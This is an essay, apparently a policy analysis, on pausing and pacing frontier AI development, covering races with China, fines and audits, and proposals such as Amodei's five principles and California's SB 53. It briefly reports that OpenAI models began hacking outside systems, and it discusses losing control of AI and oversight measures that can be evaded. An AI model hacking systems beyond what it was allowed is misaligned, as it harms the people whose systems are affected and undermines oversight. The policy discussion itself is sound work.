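Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting AI progress and resuming it later from a worse position "seems like a blunder". A pause could lead to a worse position by letting hardware and ideas accumulate. Chip factories keep running and researchers keep thinking, so the first model after the pause could be a much bigger jump in capability than anyone is used to.

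A rough calculation shows how large the jump might be. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* cites estimates by Epoch AI that each year the computing power used in training grows four- to fivefold and better algorithms triple what a given amount of computing power can achieve. If computing power grows 4.5-fold, the two together increase effective computing power 13.5-fold a year.

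| Length of pause | Effective computing power available afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.35 times |
| Six months | 3.7 times |
| One year | 13.5 times |

After a pause, developers reach in one step the level they would otherwise have reached in several. They end up no further ahead, but they skip the models in between, which might have misbehaved in ways that gave a warning. Losing those models matters little after a six-week pause but could be serious after a year, although a pause that long would probably also lead companies to order fewer chips.

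A developer can avoid most of the jump by restarting gradually, for example by limiting each new model to twice the effective computing power of the last one and testing each before training the next. This is close to what Leicht means by pacing. Developers or governments choose how fast AI progresses, and slow it down when security and institutions can't keep up, rather than stopping and starting. Leicht acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to do this in practice.

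Accumulating ideas also shorten the delay that a limit on hardware can produce, but they don't eliminate it. The commenter imagines that dangerous AI is five years away and that governments freeze the largest training run at today's size. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the danger would arrive in about twelve years, a delay of seven. If they improved sixfold a year, the delay would be about four years. The calculation is crude, and it assumes that researchers can keep finding better algorithms without running bigger experiments.

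Safety research also accumulates during a pause. The world resumes from a worse position if the next jump in capabilities has grown more than the ability to handle it, and that ability grows only if people work on it during the pause.

### A month's lead over China

Zuckerberg objects even to short delays. He believes any policy that slowed American releases, "even by a month", could add significant risk to American leadership while foreign models advanced quickly. He argues that rivals copy innovations within months and that customers always want the best model, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". He thinks falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a bigger national security problem than any particular danger from the technology.

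Meta has its own reasons to dislike delays, since it is trying to catch up with the leading developers. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, points out that Zuckerberg did not join Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk when they all called for pacing in September. But a rival government really could use a month's delay to catch up, regardless of who raises the concern.

Zuckerberg doesn't estimate how much a month's delay would raise the risk. If American developers are six to twelve months ahead, as Amodei believes, a month would use up between 8% and 17% of their lead. If losing the lead would cost the United States and its allies $5 trillion, and a month's delay made this 0.1 percentage points more likely, that would add $5 billion to the cost of the delay. A delay that would otherwise cost $1 billion would then cost $6 billion, and to be worthwhile it would have to make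 a $200 billion accident 3 percentage points less likely instead of 0.5. On these numbers, competition with China rules out some delays that would otherwise be worthwhile, but the case for delays that guard against the largest harms remains strong.

Zuckerberg's account of how rivals catch up also weakens his claim. If they copy what they can see, a later release gives them less to copy. He defends distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, but foreign developers can't distil a model they can't use. American companies lose sales when they delay a release, and adoption at home may slow, but their best models remain just as capable. Delaying training does reduce capability somewhat. Even then, a developer that spends the time securing its weights may be protecting the country's lead, because a thief who copied them could erase that lead at once.

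Zuckerberg also concedes that when American developers are more than a few months ahead, taking longer to deal with new risks "may lead to safer solutions". Amodei estimates that their lead is already that large.

As an alternative to waiting, Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of their models during training, along with technical staff, so the government can start securing critical systems early. This is a good way to shorten the delay a check causes, because the work overlaps with training. But an unfinished model may lack abilities that the final one has, and may behave differently. Someone would still have to test the finished version, and a government that found a serious problem in it would still face the choice of whether to delay its release.

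Zuckerberg's comparison leaves out some dangers of racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three. The United States might lose the race. The race might lead to war, because each side could fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, and because governments might hand more military decisions to AI to save time. The winner might also lose control of its AI, and then it would hardly matter which country had won. The first danger can also support Zuckerberg, since a country worried about losing has a reason to hurry, but the other two get worse the more both sides hurry.

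Rendall and colleagues also argue that China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that treats every month as decisive could provoke the race it fears. But outsiders can't be sure what Chinese leaders intend, and those intentions may change, so waiting may be riskier than it looks.

The case for the many years of delay that the AI Futures Project wants depends on the answer, but the case for a few weeks doesn't, because the United States would probably still be ahead afterwards. Lifland accepts this, and says that if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American developers should resume work as slowly as they could without losing.

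## Making the same checks bind every developer

A developer that delays alone falls behind its rivals, but it falls behind much less if they have to delay too. For that reason, some people who made voluntary promises, and many who doubt such promises will last, now want rules for every frontier company. Such rules change what developers do only if someone can find out who broke them and penalize those developers heavily.

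### What a penalty does to the race

In the two-developer game, a developer that skipped the checks earned 64 instead of 50 if its rival checked, and 40 instead of 20 if its rival skipped. If a regulator fines developers for skipping, and the fine costs them more than 20 on average, checking is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the fine costs between 14 and 20 on average, checking is better only for a developer that trusts its rival to check, so two developers that distrust each other could still both skip.

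The average cost of a fine depends on how often the regulator catches violations. If it catches half of them, the fine has to exceed 40. If audits raise that share to 80%, a fine of just over 25 is enough.

| Share of violations the regulator catches | Fine needed to make checking the better choice |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 200 |
| 20% | More than 100 |
| 50% | More than 40 |
| 80% | More than 25 |

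If the regulator catches fewer than one violation in five, the fine would have to exceed 100, the full value of winning the race, and many companies couldn't pay it. Lawmakers therefore can't make up for weak audits just by raising the fine. Audits without a fine don't solve the problem either, since a developer that cares only about winning would skip the checks and accept the bad report.

The fine needed also depends on the audit's accuracy. Suppose an audit catches 80% of the developers that skip the checks but wrongly accuses 20% of those that do them. Doing the checks then lowers a developer's chance of a fine by only 60 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 33. Developers that did the checks would still lose about 7 on average to wrongful fines, which is a good reason to let them appeal.

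If neither developer skips the checks and the audits are accurate, neither pays a penalty. Each then expects 50, instead of the 40 it would get if both skipped. A developer can therefore sincerely want a law that would punish it for skipping, as long as the law would punish its rival too.

But if a disaster would harm only outsiders, skipping the checks gains a developer 30 whatever its rival does, so even with 80% detection the fine has to exceed 37.5 to deter this. The developers would also have no reason to ask for the law, because they expect 50 each with or without it. So AI companies' requests for regulation are most believable when the danger threatens the companies themselves, and lawmakers shouldn't expect the same enthusiasm for rules about other harms.

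### Promises without penalties

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* quotes their request for "the option to buy time" and lists Amodei and some Meta executives among the signatories. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of signatories at 1,134, while Axios gives more than 1,200, perhaps because people kept signing.

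Anthropic had already called in June for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, which Axios describes as a first for a leading developer. The letter added evidence that staff at rival companies saw the problem the same way. But employees can't commit their employers to anything, and an option to slow down doesn't settle when to use it or who would check. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. This suggests that OpenAI wouldn't fight the idea, but it also means that a company the framework would restrain had some influence over how demanding the request was.

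On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

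*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no fine under it. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that advertised audits it had never commissioned would risk FTC action. Still, it is hard to prove that a company has broken a one-page promise, especially when the company decides what its four layers consist of.

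If the outside evaluators publish what they find, the Accord could do more good by showing each developer whether its rivals are still running the checks. Internal controls are less reassuring. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Amodei called the Accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished. The Accord's text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

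### OpenAI's shared limits

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants shared rules partly so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

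OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the actual next three words in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. It would get the same score if each word had been one of four equally likely options.

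Perplexity is easy to measure and gives a single number, so developers would find it harder to dispute than a laboratory trial of weapons advice. But they would all need to use the same text that none of their models had trained on. They would also need a common unit, because different models split words into different pieces. An independent tester with a secret collection of documents could solve both problems.

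Abilities that perplexity misses are harder to deal with. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, including hacking, without making it better at predicting text. A developer near a limit might also deliberately train its model to predict badly. Perplexity could be a useful rough measure of progress, but it would be a poor way to detect any particular danger.

OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is closer to what matters for safety, although someone has to judge whether they can. The proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, and what would happen to those that didn't. Without checks or penalties, each developer would face the same temptation as before.

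### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his own plan on the same day, as an outline for legislation. Its five principles, summarised in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
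2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
3. Each company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. The government would block models that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

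In September, Amodei also considered capping the computing power developers could use for capabilities research. In *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) explains that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a developer from training a model even if the danger wasn't imminent. Amodei asks for a defined procedure so that officials can't make such decisions arbitrarily or in secret.

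A power to block models could deter violations better than a fine. Suppose the regulator held back the release of any developer caught skipping checks until a rival had won the race. If the regulator caught half of violations, skipping against a careful rival would be worth 32 instead of 64, less than the 50 a developer could get by checking. Against a rival that skipped and wasn't caught, skipping would be worth 20, the same as checking. Detection above 50% would therefore make checking the better choice in both cases, whether or not the developer could pay a fine.

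The wait is the most unusual of the five. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) interprets the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 as a sign of competitive pressure. If so, those 46 to 76 days roughly measure how much longer a common rule could make the wait than one company is prepared to accept alone. However, Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

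A developer could easily break a wait without outsiders noticing, for example if a researcher asks a new model to improve training code on day 20. Embedded evaluators would need records of what staff use each model for. They would also have to judge what counts as forbidden research, because Anthropic lets staff use a new model for safety and security work during its own wait. A method that makes training easier to monitor could also make it more efficient, and a developer in a hurry would be tempted to call it safety work.

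The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework from earlier in the year in which Anthropic filled in some of the practical details. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, a safeguard the Gujarat pollution audits showed was needed. The framework also includes civil penalties for false statements, which would help when an auditor relies on information the developer provides.

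Congress has passed none of this. Parekh notes that Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill for January, when their party takes control of both houses, but the president would still have to sign it. The White House has proposed its own framework, which had not become law when AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarised it in July. The framework would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, whereas Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

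### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

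*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own safeguards, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives officials some means of checking it. The evidence should also help lawmakers write better rules later. The report calls the law a first step and says California still needs a stronger supply of evaluators and a way to handle AI that improves itself.

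A developer can comply with SB 53 by writing a weak framework and following it. The law may even discourage strong promises, because a developer that promises more has more ways to break the law. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, which the law allowed.

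Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments it closely resembles California's law, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Ziosi notes that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

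Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. For models already on sale on that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for a company to show that it meets these duties. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance another way. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand access to a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

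| Route | Status in December 2026 | What developers must do | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Set up four layers of controls and auditing | The company, its board and outside evaluators | No legal penalty under the Accord |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Proposal | Prove safeguards before passing each limit | Not stated | Not stated |
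| Amodei's five principles | Proposal | Assess risks, accept tests and evaluators, wait 60 to 90 days, respect thresholds | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The government can block training or release |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | State officials, with no compulsory outside audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
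| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue, and orders to withdraw a model |

Anthropic takes in $1 million in roughly eight minutes. Even if an audit were certain to catch a violation, a single fine of that size under California's law could not outweigh the gain from releasing an important model early. The law probably works mostly by making developers disclose information and by damaging their reputations if they break their commitments.

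The maximum European fine of 3% of a year's revenue equals eleven days of sales, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. If a new model would raise sales by 10%, delaying it for about 110 days would lose the same amount of revenue. If a developer has a 50% chance of being caught, the maximum fine should therefore deter it from skipping any check that takes less than about 55 days. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the European rules mainly concern models that companies put on the market, so they might not cover a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own research.

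A new Californian bill shows the risk of introducing penalties before audits. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 8. From April 2027, it would cap the share of computing power the largest developers could devote to frontier AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. Each violation could bring a daily fine of up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

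These fines could be enormous, but the bill requires independent verification of developers' computing figures only from October 2028, eighteen months after the cap begins. Until then the regulator could not audit them, and developers could choose whichever measurement method suited them best. If this left a 10% chance of catching a violation, the fine in the two-developer game would have to be twice the prize to deter violations. Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of the organisations sponsoring it, so their complaint that its verification is too weak and slow carries some weight. Bringing the audits forward would probably strengthen the bill more than raising the fines.

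### When slowing down together looks like a cartel

Developers could try to bind one another by contract without waiting for Congress, though such a contract might be illegal. They could agree to pause when a model failed a test, let the same auditors into every company, and make any developer that cheated pay the others.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint pause is legally risky because it limits how much the companies produce, which is a classic cartel practice.

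The suspicion has some basis. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $3 billion on a new model, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other. If they agree not to build the new models, each saves $3 billion, and their customers keep paying for the old ones. An agreement to pause for safety could save them just as much. A court would have to decide whether the developers had agreed to pause for safety or to save money, relying mostly on evidence from the companies.

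Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most practical and useful safety measure, and also one of the hardest to defend. He finds a similar problem in OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could stop competing without the rival's agreement, but it would need that agreement to assist the rival, and the two could then look like competitors conspiring to sell less.

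Other forms of cooperation are safer. Developers can set common technical standards, test one another's released models, exchange safety methods and report accidents to each other, while each decides for itself what to release and when. The risk grows when they exchange plans for unreleased products. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale, and Felstead suspects that fear of regulators was one reason. A go-between can also help by passing on warnings without the commercial details. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), gives the example of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The forum runs an information-sharing arrangement, although few details are public.

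A developer can also pause alone and publish its reasons, since the Sherman Act's ban applies to agreements. A public offer to pause if rivals do the same is riskier, because the FTC has treated invitations to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted. Companies may lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, and obey it once it passes, without the antitrust risk of a private pact. White House encouragement doesn't remove that risk, because only legislation can exempt an agreement from the Sherman Act.

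Many safety agreements would probably survive in court, but the prospect of a lawsuit can still put companies off. A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times its losses. Felstead suggests several ways for the government to reduce the uncertainty:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gives joint research gentler treatment but excludes agreements to restrict output. An exception could cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.
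- Congress could exempt exchanges of information about AI dangers, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could replace their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and say which safety work they consider acceptable.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before they carry it out.

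New guidelines would be quickest, because they don't need a vote in Congress. But they couldn't stop a private plaintiff from suing, so companies would probably still want a change in the law before they agreed to a joint pause. Any exemption should require someone outside the industry to confirm that the danger is real. Otherwise, the leading developers could use the exemption to suspend competition whenever it suited them.

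### Whether the leaders are writing rules for themselves

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when regulation ends up serving the companies it was meant to restrain, often by burdening their competitors. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic gets accused of this because it supports regulation.

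The accusation is plausible. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and writes risk reports, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Some experts who advise on the rules also go on to work for the companies or the regulators. Of the people who worked on Ziosi's report about SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives developers' incident reports.

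But several parts of the plan would be odd requests from a company seeking protection. Such a company would normally want one federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to be free to go further than federal law, and he writes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". He would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. A required wait for models that advance the frontier would restrain the leading developer most, and Anthropic is at or near the front.

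Sacks' preferred arrangement, the Accord, has a similar problem because the companies police themselves. This gives them at least as much influence over their own rules as they would have over a law debated in Congress. The risk of capture is a good reason to keep companies away from details such as who picks the auditors and where the thresholds lie, but it is a weak argument against having binding rules.

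In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) opposes Amodei's plan from the other direction. Karpf accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them when they're inconvenient, and that the industry shouldn't design its own regulation. Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. Karpf also argues that embedded evaluators, without the threat of government fines that backs bank supervisors, would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

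The November plan answers part of the criticism Karpf made in September. It no longer relies on companies to regulate themselves, because it calls for compulsory tests by agencies or licensed testers and for government power to block a model. But the plan is only a proposal so far, and until a legislature acts, Karpf's description of evaluators with no power behind them remains accurate.

Karpf is also right to worry about pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator who earns a fifth of that will probably apply for one eventually. Paying 100 evaluators $1 million each would fix this for $100 million a year, a little more than half a day of Anthropic's sales. A public body could pay the salaries from a levy on the frontier developers, which would also keep the evaluators from depending on the company they watch. The obstacle is political, since governments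 rarely pay anyone that much.

### The burden on smaller developers

A fixed cost takes up a much larger share of a small company's revenue. The thirty specialists would cost about $3.5 million, which is half an hour's revenue for Anthropic but more than a sixth of the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in annual sales. If every developer had to pay this, some of the smaller ones would close or sell to the leaders, and the field would become more concentrated.

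Lawmakers have mostly dealt with this by exempting small companies. For a company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, the same tests would cost 0.7% of revenue. SB 27's cap would apply only to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations.

The exemptions create gaps, though. As algorithms improve, dangerous models can be trained with fewer operations, so a threshold stated in operations misses more of them. Lifland and colleagues expect that large developers could avoid much of SB 27 by doing their research with models just below the threshold. They also worry that start-ups could use the leaders' newest models for research without waiting, and that the results would reach the leaders.

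A threshold based on what a model can do would close most of these gaps, but someone would have to test small developers' models to see which ones cross it. Public money could pay for a cheap first test, with the expensive audit required only if the model does badly. A start-up would lose some time but little money. If its model were as dangerous as a leader's, the company's small size would not justify an exemption.

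### Developers outside the rules

National rules can reach some foreign developers through sales. A Chinese or American company that wants European customers has to meet the European rules, and the fine for breaking them depends on its worldwide revenue. But a government has little power over a company that doesn't sell in its market, or over one that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

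An outsider that skips the checks matters more the closer it is to the developers that follow the rules. In the two-developer game, a developer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 20% if it has to check while an equal rival skips. If the outsider is far behind, skipping might raise its chance of winning only from 5% to 10%, so the developers that follow the rules would lose a combined 5 percentage points. A rule that covers only the leading countries can work while their developers have a comfortable lead, but it becomes harder to sustain as the lead shrinks.

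Amodei would protect American developers' lead over China with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. Waits of 60 to 90 days are short compared with the lead he thinks those developers sometimes have. But the controls may harden China's view that the United States wants to win the race rather than slow it. He proposes to negotiate with China on safety at the same time, and the two policies will be difficult to combine.

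A treaty would have to work without a regulator, because nobody can fine a major power as California can fine a company. Each country's main penalty would be its threat to start racing again if the other cheated. As in the repeated game, the threat works only if cheating is likely to be detected. Large data centres would be the easiest to monitor, because they use a lot of electricity and need chips from very few suppliers. The research done inside them would be much harder to observe, and better algorithms would make smaller, hidden sites more useful over time. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would let each government report accidents to the other, but it wouldn't let either check that the other had reported them all.
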